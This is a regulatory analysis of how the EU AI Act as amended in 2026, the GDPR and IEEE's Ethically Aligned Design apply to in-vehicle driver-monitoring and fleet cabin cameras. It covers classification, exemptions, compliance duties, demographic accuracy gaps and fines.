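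A driver monitor fitted at the factory is high-risk under the AI Act because it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party approval. Under Article 2(2), however, the full high-risk duties do not apply. The carmaker does not have to carry out the Act's conformity assessment for its distraction warning or enter the warning in the Act's database, and the requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy do not bind the carmaker directly. Compliance guides from vendors often overlook Article 2(2) and assign the full duties.

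The guides can still be useful to a company that sells the same detection software to carmakers and fleets. The fleet product may have to meet the full requirements because of how employers use it, so the company may prefer to build both versions to the stricter standard. A carmaker could also ask for that standard in a contract because it expects vehicle law to change.

### Cameras added after sale

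Fleet cameras that hauliers install in existing trucks fit this scheme poorly. The European Commission accepts that an add-on can be a safety component even if customers buy it separately. A supplier could therefore claim that its camera is a vehicle safety component under Section B, and so exempt from nearly the whole Act.

The argument is unconvincing because nobody examines the camera during type approval. The General Safety Regulation provides for separate approval of add-on systems for speed assistance, reversing detection and crash recording, but not for drowsiness or distraction warnings. Section B makes sense only if vehicle law controls the risk instead of the AI Act, and vehicle law does not control the risk from a camera that the haulier mounts on the dashboard.

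A fleet camera with a mobile connection is also radio equipment, which belongs to Section A, but this is unlikely to make it high-risk. According to the European Commission, manufacturers of radio equipment may assess their own products for safety risks. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment required solely because of other risks, such as interference with the radio spectrum, does not count towards high-risk classification. The classification of most fleet cameras therefore depends on how employers use them.

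### Links from vehicle law back to the AI Act

The AI Act's requirements can still affect factory-fitted systems through vehicle law. Article 107 of the AI Act added a paragraph to Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858 that requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts delegated acts concerning AI safety components under Article 5(3). Those delegated acts update the list of laws that vehicles must comply with, but they do not contain the detailed rules for driver monitoring.

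The other link is Article 11(3) of the General Safety Regulation, which imposes the same duty on the Commission when it adopts implementing acts on automated vehicles, including rules for availability monitors. It does not cover the drowsiness and distraction warnings that every new car must have. The Commission regulates those through delegated acts under Article 6(6), which has no equivalent clause, so they have no specific link to the AI Act's requirements.

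Even for availability monitors, the link may have little effect. It applies only when the Commission adopts a new implementing act, and there is no deadline for that. Much of the technical detail also comes from United Nations rules. The Commission can bring these into EU law through delegated acts under Article 4 of the General Safety Regulation, and the duty does not apply to those acts.

The gap is more conspicuous because lawmakers made corrections for machinery and aviation in 2026 but not for cars. They moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but ordered the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they also extended the duty to take the requirements into account to seven more articles of the aviation regulation.

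| Product | What the Commission must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Adopt rules that reflect the requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Availability monitors | Take the requirements into account in new implementing acts | None |
| Drowsiness and distraction warnings | No specific duty | None |

According to Recital 27 of the 2026 regulation, the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The Commission is free to do this for the warnings, and its report on vehicle safety systems, due by July 2027, would be a natural occasion. But a recital cannot create a duty, so carmakers have no date to prepare for.

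### Worker monitoring and mood detection

An AI system can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, and two of its entries matter for cabin cameras.

Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition outside the workplace ban. A car that infers the driver's mood to choose music or lighting falls under it, even if the estimate never leaves the vehicle. The European Commission takes the same view of a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. Oddly, software that chooses a playlist to cheer up the driver has to meet the full high-risk requirements, while software that assesses whether the driver is awake enough to take over a moving car does not. This is because vehicle law covers the takeover, but no other product law covers mood inference.

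Point 4(b) covers worker management systems that providers intend to be used to make decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Recital 57 also covers people who work through platforms, so self-employed couriers are not excluded.

Point 4(b) probably doesn't cover a standalone alarm that wakes the driver and sends nothing to the employer, because nobody uses it to evaluate a worker. It clearly covers a fleet product that ranks drivers by the distance they travelled at risk. Seeing Machines' Guardian is a less clear case, but it is probably covered too, because managers see its confirmed alerts and can act on them.

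A supplier of such a product might object that its purpose is to prevent crashes, not to manage staff, but point 4(b) has no safety exception, unlike the workplace ban on emotion recognition. Using human analysts does not change the classification either, since the European Commission holds that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III. The supplier's best argument is that an alert about a sleeping driver concerns an emergency, not the driver's performance, but this argument weakens once the portal stores alerts under the driver's name.

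Suppliers cannot avoid classification by splitting a product into modules. If a fatigue detector feeds a separate scoring program, and together they materially influence decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as one system. An employer can also change a product's classification. Under Article 25, a haulier that scores drivers using records from a system sold only as an in-cab alarm can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then normally help the haulier comply, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

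The hardest case is a truck with a factory-fitted camera that sounds the compulsory warning and also sends scores to the fleet manager. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems that are high-risk as vehicle safety components. If one system performs both functions, a truck maker could claim the exemption for all of it. The better reading is that the scoring must meet the requirements for worker monitoring, because it has its own purpose, which type approval does not examine. The 2026 regulation settles which procedure applies when a system falls under both Annex III and Section A, but it has no equivalent rule for Section B.

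### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under Annex III if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
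- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption does not apply to safety components under Article 6(1). Nor does it apply to a system that profiles people, even if the system meets one of the exemption's conditions. As in the GDPR, profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

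This exclusion covers nearly every fleet camera under point 4(b). A drowsiness score linked to a driver is an automated evaluation of that driver's condition, and a ranking of drivers evaluates their reliability. Most of these cameras would fail the four conditions anyway, because the European Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as merely preparatory. Mood detection is also hard to exempt, since judging somebody's emotional state is almost by definition evaluating a personal aspect of them.

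Some supporting software could still qualify for the exemption, such as a program that blurs passengers' faces before clips reach an analyst or converts video into another format. Such a program performs a narrow task and does not evaluate anyone. It must be separable from the scoring system and must not affect its results.

A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 regulation shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can review the claim and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. However, a supplier does not have to register if it considers its camera to be outside Annex III altogether because it does not consider an in-cab alarm a tool for managing workers. The register will therefore not show which suppliers made that decision.

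### Notices and the lowest tier

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required the deployer of an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. A taxi firm that estimates passengers' moods must tell them by the time they are first exposed to the system. Drowsiness and distraction warnings do not require this notice because they do not recognise emotions, although the GDPR's duties to inform people may still apply.

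A private motorist is not a deployer, and so has no duty to tell a passenger that the car detects moods. The carmaker is the provider, and Article 50(3) does not apply to providers. The carmaker might also be a deployer if it runs the mood service on its own servers. If all processing stays in the car, the carmaker is not a deployer, and the Act does not require anyone to inform the passenger.

Systems that fit none of the categories above belong to the lowest tier, which the Act hardly regulates. The standalone cab alarm is the main example. A haulier that uses one must support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to understand and use such systems. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

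### Dates

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so lawmakers postponed both dates. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

| System | Tier | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
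| Fleet camera that infers drivers' emotions without a medical or safety reason | Prohibited | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotion recognition outside the ban | Notice by the deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Emotion recognition outside the ban | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Fleet camera that scores drivers or reports on them | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of a Section A product | High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
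| Compulsory warning or availability monitor | High-risk, Section B | No date for the requirements |

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt the whole model. A supplier that launches a fleet camera in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical units for years without meeting the requirements.

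The advantage may not last, because suppliers regularly update their detection software. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new footage counts as a significant change in design, but adding a driver ranking to a system that previously only sounded an alarm almost certainly does. The transition does not affect the ban on emotion recognition at work.

### Type-approved systems and the ban on emotion recognition

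It is unsettled whether Articles 5 and 50 apply to an AI system that is high-risk as part of a type-approved vehicle. The wording of Article 2(2) suggests that they do not, because "only" the listed provisions apply and neither article is on the list. Lawmakers could have included the Article 5 prohibitions when they rewrote the list in July 2026 and added several provisions. They also made the general rules on real-world testing subject to Article 5, but did not repeat this in Article 60a, which covers Section B products.

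There are good arguments against the literal reading. The word "only" in Article 2(2) cannot be entirely literal, because the list also omits the definitions in Article 3, which are needed to apply Article 6(1). Defenders of the literal reading can reply that a classification rule implies its definitions, while a ban is a separate rule. A stronger argument is that Article 2(2) is meant to avoid duplicating the safety requirements in vehicle law, which contains no ban on reading workers' emotions. It would be odd if an employer could lawfully use a prohibited practice merely because the truck maker had installed the software.

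Article 2(2) applies to systems "classified as high-risk" under Article 6(1), but that rule does not apply to products until 2 August 2028. Arguably, then, Article 2(2) does not yet exempt any vehicle system from the ban. The opposing view is that "classified as high-risk" describes a type of system, regardless of when the classification takes effect.

The question matters little for the compulsory warnings, which do not infer emotions. It does not arise for software that reads moods for comfort, because such software is not a safety component and Article 2(2) does not cover it. This leaves systems that infer emotions for safety, such as a factory-fitted monitor that detects rage and limits a truck's speed. Even if Article 5 applies to such a monitor, the article's safety exception may allow it. The main consequence would then be that Article 50(3) would require a haulier to tell its drivers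 that the monitor reads their emotions. If the haulier is responsible for personal data that the monitor processes, the GDPR requires it to inform them anyway.

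## What the AI Act's high-risk requirements demand

From 2 December 2027, the provider of a fleet camera that scores drivers or reports on them must meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces these requirements, Articles 8 to 15, as amended in July 2026. The articles set goals but no figures, such as a minimum detection rate for sleeping drivers or a limit on false alarms, so the provider has to choose its own targets, justify them and keep the evidence.

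In most cases nobody outside the company examines that evidence before the camera goes on sale. Article 43 lets providers of worker-management systems assess their own products, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. But providers of software that recognises emotions need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

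### Risks and records

Article 9 requires the provider to maintain a risk management system for the product's whole life. The system must cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. A fleet camera can endanger drivers by missing a microsleep, but frequent false alarms are dangerous too, because drivers learn to ignore them. Misuse includes drivers covering the lens and managers treating every fatigue alert as misconduct.

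The provider must reduce risks through design where technically feasible, and address the remaining risks through information and training. If a provider could keep drivers' names out of the manager's portal, it would therefore struggle to defend a product that shows the names and only warns against ranking drivers.

The provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It might commit to detecting 90% of eye closures longer than two seconds, with at most one false drowsiness alert in ten hours. The evidence would be a risk file, a test plan dated before the tests, the results, and a reasoned statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The plan's date matters because a provider that picks its threshold after seeing the results can pass almost any product.

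Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the product complies. It covers the design, the training data, the test reports and the plan for monitoring the camera after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 12 also requires that the camera be able to log relevant events automatically, but it does not require video. A useful log could contain the time of each alert, the software version, a measure of image quality and the reviewer's verdict. A provider could test the log by giving an auditor a sample and checking whether the auditor can reconstruct why an alarm sounded.

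### Instructions, oversight and robustness

Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that state the system's accuracy, the conditions that reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) lists poor lighting, reflective or dark-tinted glasses and large head movements as conditions that make an eye-closure detector less accurate. A supplier of similar software would have to tell hauliers about these weaknesses and should have test results for each. A haulier could then decide, for example, not to rely on the camera for night drivers who wear glasses.

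Human oversight under Article 14 mainly concerns the analysts who review alerts and the managers who act on them. They must be able to understand the camera's limits, notice when they trust it too much, overrule an alert and stop the system. A portal that only lets reviewers confirm alerts would fail this requirement. A provider could test oversight by mixing known false alarms into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they reject.

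Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life. The camera has to cope with vibration, a dirty lens and low sun, or at least detect when it can no longer see the driver. It also needs new tests after updates. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a model changes its weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a camera that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on connected products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

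The article also addresses systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose a supplier retrains its detector only on alerts that analysts have confirmed. If the detector misses a driver's microsleeps, they never enter the new training data, and the detector does not improve for that driver. The supplier could break this feedback loop by having analysts check random clips without alerts, but it would then collect more footage of people who were driving normally.

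### Unequal accuracy between drivers

A system can have good overall accuracy and still work badly for some people. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) tested five published gaze models on Gaze360, a public collection of 197,588 video frames. Face-analysis software and a human checker labelled the people in the frames as Caucasian, Asian or Afro-American. The Afro-American group had only 12,950 frames, less than 7% of the total, and all five models made their largest errors on it.

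| Model | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8° | 10.2° | 10.7° |
| MCGaze | 10.3° | 11.3° | 11.7° |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4° | 11.0° | 11.8° |
| PureGaze | 10.7° | 11.1° | 12.3° |
| GazeTR | 10.2° | 11.4° | 11.7° |

The average error was 9–15% larger for Afro-American than for Caucasian people. Differences between men and women were smaller, at 0.2 to 0.8 degrees. On GazeCapture, a collection of 2.4 million frames not used in training, four of the five models again had larger errors for Afro-American people, by up to 4.4 degrees, while the fifth was wrong by about 40 degrees for everyone.

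These results are a warning to camera suppliers, but they don't measure how the suppliers' products perform. The models worked on ordinary images, and skin tones probably differ less under the infrared light that driver cameras use. The significance tests also overstate how certain the differences are, because they treat each frame as a separate observation even though many frames show the same person.

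Whether an extra error of 1.5 degrees matters in a car depends on where the driver is looking. The compulsory distraction warning leaves a 10-degree margin around the windscreen and windows, which should absorb a small difference. But the extra error adds to others, which can be large. *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) reports a mean error of 4.58 degrees on the road for a gaze tracker built into glasses. One driver looked at number plates in 41 scenes, and the offset changed from session to session.

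Rebalancing the training data does not reliably remove the gap. Akgül and colleagues tried showing the models more images of the smaller groups and giving errors on these groups more weight. The two most effective methods each improved only 77 of 160 fairness comparisons. With one model, duplicating images of the smaller groups widened the gap between Caucasian and Afro-American people from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. With another, a different sampling method narrowed it from 1.5 to 0.7 degrees, partly because errors for Caucasian people grew. Akgül and colleagues suggest that if low contrast makes eyes harder to see in some images, repeating those images adds no information.

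The clearest warning about drowsiness detection comes from *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019), which reports that models trained on two public datasets reached only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on a more representative test set with darker-skinned people. Models trained on a third dataset performed well overall but failed systematically for certain groups. Detection software has improved greatly since then, but the 2026 gaze results suggest that the underlying problem remains. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, found that most studies used participants of a single ethnicity and often did not report which. It also cites several studies that found lower accuracy for people who wear glasses.

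Eye shape can affect the accuracy of detectors that rely on the eye aspect ratio. In a hypothetical example, the software counts an eye as closed below a ratio of 0.20. A reading that is 0.03 too low does not affect a driver whose open eyes have a ratio of 0.32, but it makes the eyes of a driver with a ratio of 0.22 appear closed. The second driver would get false alarms while awake. Eyelids that droop with age can have a similar effect.

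*How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026) describes a test design that camera suppliers could adapt. It compares accuracy across five age bands, by region and by gender, and uses software to detect glasses and measure eye ratio and facial brightness from the video. The analysis by gender, region and age leaves out anyone with fewer than six usable measurements out of nine. This rule would be risky for a safety product, because a supplier that copied it could exclude the drivers its camera fails to track.

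### How many test drivers a group needs

Small groups produce weak evidence, however long the test lasts. Suppose that a provider tests 25 drivers from one group and that 4 of them get repeated false alarms. The observed rate, p, is 4 ÷ 25, or 16%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With n = 25 drivers and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the group's true rate of repeated false alarms lies between about 6% and 35%. If the rate among other drivers is 5%, the group may be hardly worse off or may have the problem seven times as often, so the test is largely inconclusive. Even if none of the 25 drivers had repeated false alarms, the upper limit would be 13%.

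The provider would need about 200 drivers from the group to narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points either side of 16%. Filming the same 25 people for longer would make each person's result more reliable but add little information about the rest of the group. Three bands of skin tone, four of age, and drivers with and without glasses make 24 combinations, or 4,800 drivers at 200 each. Few suppliers could test every combination, so they need to explain which ones they chose. Lighting is easier to cover because the same driver can be tested by day and by night.

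If the test included another 475 drivers, 8 of whom had repeated false alarms, the overall rate would be 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%, which would not reveal the problem.

### Data governance under Article 10

Article 10 requires providers to look for such differences by examining their training, validation and testing data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data and how to close them. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page describes the required data as representative and free of errors, but the binding text is less strict, requiring data that are "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

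What counts as sufficient depends on the intended purpose. A camera for long-distance trucks needs footage from truck cabs at night, filmed from the angle at which hauliers will mount it. A supplier that trained its model on office workers at their desks would have a gap to explain. Much of the evidence for a fleet camera would consist of:

- the number of people in each group, not just the number of frames
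- where the footage came from and why the original controller collected it
- how the labellers decided that a driver was drowsy, and how often they disagreed
- missed detections and false alarms for each group, with intervals
- known gaps and the plan for closing them

The labels need particular scrutiny because labellers who judge drowsiness from half-closed eyes may mark an alert driver with narrow eyes as drowsy. The model would learn the mistake, and a test labelled by the same people would count it as a correct detection. An independent measure, such as the reaction-time test used to validate PERCLOS, would expose the problem.

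### Sensitive data for finding bias

To measure accuracy by skin tone, a provider has to record the skin tone of its test drivers. Such data can reveal ethnic origin, which GDPR Article 9 protects. Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to them. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but only for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. The article has been in force since 27 July 2026 so that providers can prepare for the high-risk requirements.

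Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for example through pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The user of the data deletes them after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
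- The processing records explain why the data were strictly necessary.

The condition on synthetic data is a meaningful constraint here. *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) used generated images to fill gaps in training data and reported better detection across all population groups. A provider would have to explain why synthetic data is not enough. A good answer is that generated faces may help train a detector but cannot prove that it works on real drivers.

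Under the ban on sharing, a haulier could record its drivers' ethnic origin to check for unequal false alarms, but it could not send these records to the camera supplier, which is usually the only party able to retrain the software. It makes more sense for the supplier to recruit its own volunteers. Under the deletion rule, however, a supplier that has corrected a bias must delete the sensitive data it would need to repeat the test on the next software version.

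A provider relying on Article 4a must still follow the GDPR's other rules, including having one of the ordinary legal bases and informing the people concerned. Age is not special-category data, so a provider can compare age groups without relying on Article 4a.

Carmakers may not be able to use Article 4a for their compulsory warnings, because it is not among the few provisions of the AI Act that apply to vehicle safety components. On a literal reading, the Act neither requires carmakers to look for bias in these warnings nor gives them permission to use sensitive data to do so. To use such data, they would probably have to rely on volunteers' explicit consent.

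### The delayed standards

Harmonised standards should eventually turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into something a provider can test, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are working on these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee's subjects include data governance, which Davenport (2025), the convenor of a working group, presented in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

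The standards are late. The European Commission had proposed linking the start date of the high-risk requirements to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates. Fleet cameras must therefore comply from December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. Article 40 now obliges the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this should spare companies from following two separate sets of standards.

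Until then, a supplier has to defend its own targets. Euro NCAP's recommended figures are an obvious reference, but its target for drowsiness is low, and citing it would do little to show that accuracy is "appropriate" in a product that hauliers buy to prevent fatigue crashes.

### What fleets must do

A haulier that uses a high-risk camera has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are suitable, which mostly means mounting the camera correctly. If the haulier has reason to think that the camera endangers people even when used as instructed, it must stop using the camera and inform the supplier and the authority.

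Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which includes malfunctions that indirectly lead to a death. A fatal crash after the camera failed to detect a sleeping driver could therefore qualify.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. French hauliers need that exception, because CNIL does not normally let them keep the times of alerts. A log of technical faults without drivers' names would be easier to keep for the full six months.

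Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the camera, but does not give them a veto. Under a recital of the Act that DATUREX reproduces, this duty leaves workers' existing rights intact, so a German works council keeps its say over monitoring technology. The Act also allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers. Article 26(7) addresses employers, so it may not cover self-employed couriers, but Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions.

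### Which operators owe a fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. For worker monitoring, the duty applies to bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. A municipal bus company is probably covered, while a private haulier that delivers to supermarkets is not.

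It is less clear whether private companies that run bus lines under a public contract are covered. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services, but not transport. The list is not exhaustive, however, and a subsidised, city-commissioned bus line serves the public interest in much the same way. A private operator of patient transport is even more likely to be covered. Ordinary taxi firms are less likely to be, although some countries regulate taxis as a public service.

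The assessment must describe how, when and how often the operator will use the camera, who is affected, the specific risks of harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what the operator will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The operator must send the result to the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, the operator may include or refer to relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment, which should avoid some duplication.

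### A driver's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that a deployer based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A driver suspended after three fatigue alerts could ask what role the camera played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer would have to say more than "the system flagged you", for instance that a manager had watched the clips and also considered the driver's hours.

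Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions takes precedence. Article 86 would then matter mainly when a manager makes a real decision with the camera's help, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover cases in which software effectively decides. Article 86 has not been postponed, but it depends on the system being classified as high-risk, so drivers can hardly rely on it before December 2027.

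### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most fleet cameras. The European Commission's AI Office takes over if the provider, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose AI model the product runs on. This is unlikely for a small eye-tracking model. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a product's documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body, for example, could use this power to ask for error rates by skin tone.

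Under Article 85, anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle complainants to a decision on their case.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the limits on fines in Article 99. For a large company, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of its worldwide annual turnover, while for a small or medium-sized one it is the lower. The last column shows the limits for a small haulier with a turnover of €30 million.

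| Breach | Large company | Small haulier |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice, such as reading workers' emotions | €35 million or 7% | €2.1 million |
| Duties of providers and deployers, and required notices | €15 million or 3% | €900,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €300,000 |

The GDPR, with its maximum fine of €20 million, remains the greater financial risk for small fleets. The AI Act's lower cap on fines also covers small mid-caps, companies slightly above the size limit, except for prohibited practices.

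Article 99's list of fines does not include Articles 27 and 86, so a bus company that skips its fundamental-rights assessment or refuses to explain a suspension will face a penalty only if national law provides one. Member states must set penalties for every infringement of the Act, but they can choose mild ones for these two infringements.

### What vehicle law would gain

If vehicle law adopted equivalents of Articles 8 to 15, as lawmakers expect, the data governance rules would improve the compulsory warnings most. Carmakers already have to submit test results from a representative sample of drivers, but they do not have to compare error rates between groups of drivers. An equivalent of Article 10 would require that comparison. An equivalent of Article 15 would make carmakers declare how accurate their systems are. That declaration should include false alarms, which the approval test does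 not limit.

The car industry's standards do not fill this gap. Ullrich and colleagues found that they lag behind general AI standards in addressing how much a system's behaviour depends on its data and in covering its whole life cycle. Their 2024 survey covers automated driving, but camera systems that detect whether a driver is awake depend on data in the same way.

Articles 8 to 15 could not be copied into vehicle law unchanged, because the logs Article 12 requires would conflict with the closed-loop rule. A compatible log would record only technical faults, such as a blocked lens, and nothing about the driver. Articles 8 to 15 also omit the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, which are in Articles 72 and 73. For machinery, the European Union told the Commission to include these duties as well. If vehicle law adopted only Articles 8 to 15, a carmaker would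 have to prove before sale that its system works for different groups of drivers, but would have no equivalent duty to check whether it still does on the road.

The new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of vehicle AI in real traffic, under a plan agreed with the authorities, to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A country that used this option could have a distraction warning tested on several hundred drivers of different ages and skin tones, with and without glasses, before any EU rule required such tests.

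## What IEEE's ethics guidance asks

The GDPR and the AI Act set minimum duties. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) aims more broadly to make human well-being a main measure of a technology's success. It argues that a product can be "legal, profitable, and safe" and still do nothing for people's well-being. A cabin camera that prevents some crashes but makes drivers feel watched all day could be an example.

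### From public drafts to the 2019 edition

The IEEE Standards Association started the *Ethically Aligned Design* project in 2015 through a volunteer programme, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. More than 100 specialists wrote the first version, which appeared in December 2016. IEEE invited comments until 6 March 2017 and received over 200 pages of them. A second version in December 2017 added five chapters and drew over 300 pages of comments.

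Both drafts contained only "candidate recommendations", because the contributors were still weighing the options. The 2019 first edition turned them into recommendations. By then more than a thousand people had taken part. The Standards Association's board endorsed the edition, but its views are the contributors' and not necessarily IEEE's official policy.

Ethically Aligned Design distinguishes creators, who design and make a system, from operators, who have the expertise to run it. In driver monitoring, the carmaker and the camera supplier are creators, and a haulier's fleet manager is an operator. The chapter on general principles mentions driverless cars several times but never a system that watches the driver, so applying it to driver monitoring requires inference.

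### The eight principles in a vehicle

The 2017 draft had five general principles. The final edition added data agency, effectiveness and competence, which are all highly relevant to cabin cameras.

| Principle | What the text requires | Inference for a driver monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect internationally recognised rights and keep systems subordinate to human judgement | Do not film breaks, and let a person decide on discipline |
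| Well-being | Make increased well-being a primary criterion of success | Count drivers' stress as well as crashes |
| Data agency | Let people access and securely share their data | Give drivers their alert history and a say in who else sees it |
| Effectiveness | Provide evidence that the system works and suits its purpose | Publish detection and false-alarm rates from real driving |
| Transparency | Make the basis of each decision discoverable | Tell the driver which behaviour triggered the alert |
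| Accountability | Give an unambiguous rationale for every decision | Record the reason for each alert and name the company responsible |
| Awareness of misuse | Guard against all potential misuses | Prevent managers from watching live video out of curiosity |
| Competence | Specify the skills that operators need, and make sure they have them | Train reviewers to recognise and overrule false alerts |

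Ethically Aligned Design is most specific about effectiveness. It recommends that creators define metrics, report sampling error, and make the results easy for users, safety certifiers and regulators to obtain. A carmaker seeking type approval submits its test results to the authorities but does not have to show them to buyers.

Reporting sampling error would also show how much testing a claim needs. Suppose that a system produces no false alerts in T hours of driving. If false alerts occur independently and at a constant rate, the upper 95% limit for that rate is:

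upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ T

A carmaker would need 60 hours of driving without a false distraction alert to show that its system meets Euro NCAP's recommendation of no more than one every 20 hours. If one false alert occurred, it would need about 95 hours in total. It would also have to spread the hours over many drivers, because false alerts depend heavily on the person.

*Ethically Aligned Design* recommends designing systems so that their creators can combine metrics from many installations, such as a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A carmaker could learn a great deal by counting alerts across a million cars, but the closed-loop rule is an obstacle to doing this for the compulsory warnings. A test fleet with volunteer drivers could supply similar figures.

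The transparency and accountability principles affect the choice of software. A system that measures eyelid opening and compares PERCLOS with a threshold can report that the driver's eyes were closed for 32% of the last minute and that the limit is 30%. A neural network that turns video directly into the label "drowsy" gives no such reason. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) acknowledges that transparency can be very difficult to build into such networks.

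Taken literally, the requirement for an unambiguous rationale would rule out a network of this kind even if it detected drowsiness better than the alternatives, and the principle includes no way to weigh that loss. A reasonable compromise is to let a network measure the driver's eyes and a simple rule decide when to warn.

On competence, Ethically Aligned Design recommends that operators write policies on who may use a system, what training users need and when they should override it. Creators should build in safeguards, such as limits on what novices can do. A fleet portal could let new reviewers classify alerts but not report drivers to a manager. The people affected should also learn the operator's role and what can happen if the operator makes a mistake, so drivers should know who reviews their clips and how to challenge a wrong verdict.

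### Cabins that read and influence emotions

The chapter on affective computing covers systems that detect, simulate or influence emotions. It warns that facial expressions may not be universal, so software trained on people from one culture may not work in another. Systems should be able to detect and adapt to such differences. A carmaker that sells a mood-sensing cabin across Europe would therefore have to test it on drivers from different cultures and keep testing after sale.

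More varied training data may not solve the problem. According to the Partnership on AI, a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues found insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. If that is right, a system that infers a driver's mood from their face fails the effectiveness principle, whether or not the driver consents.

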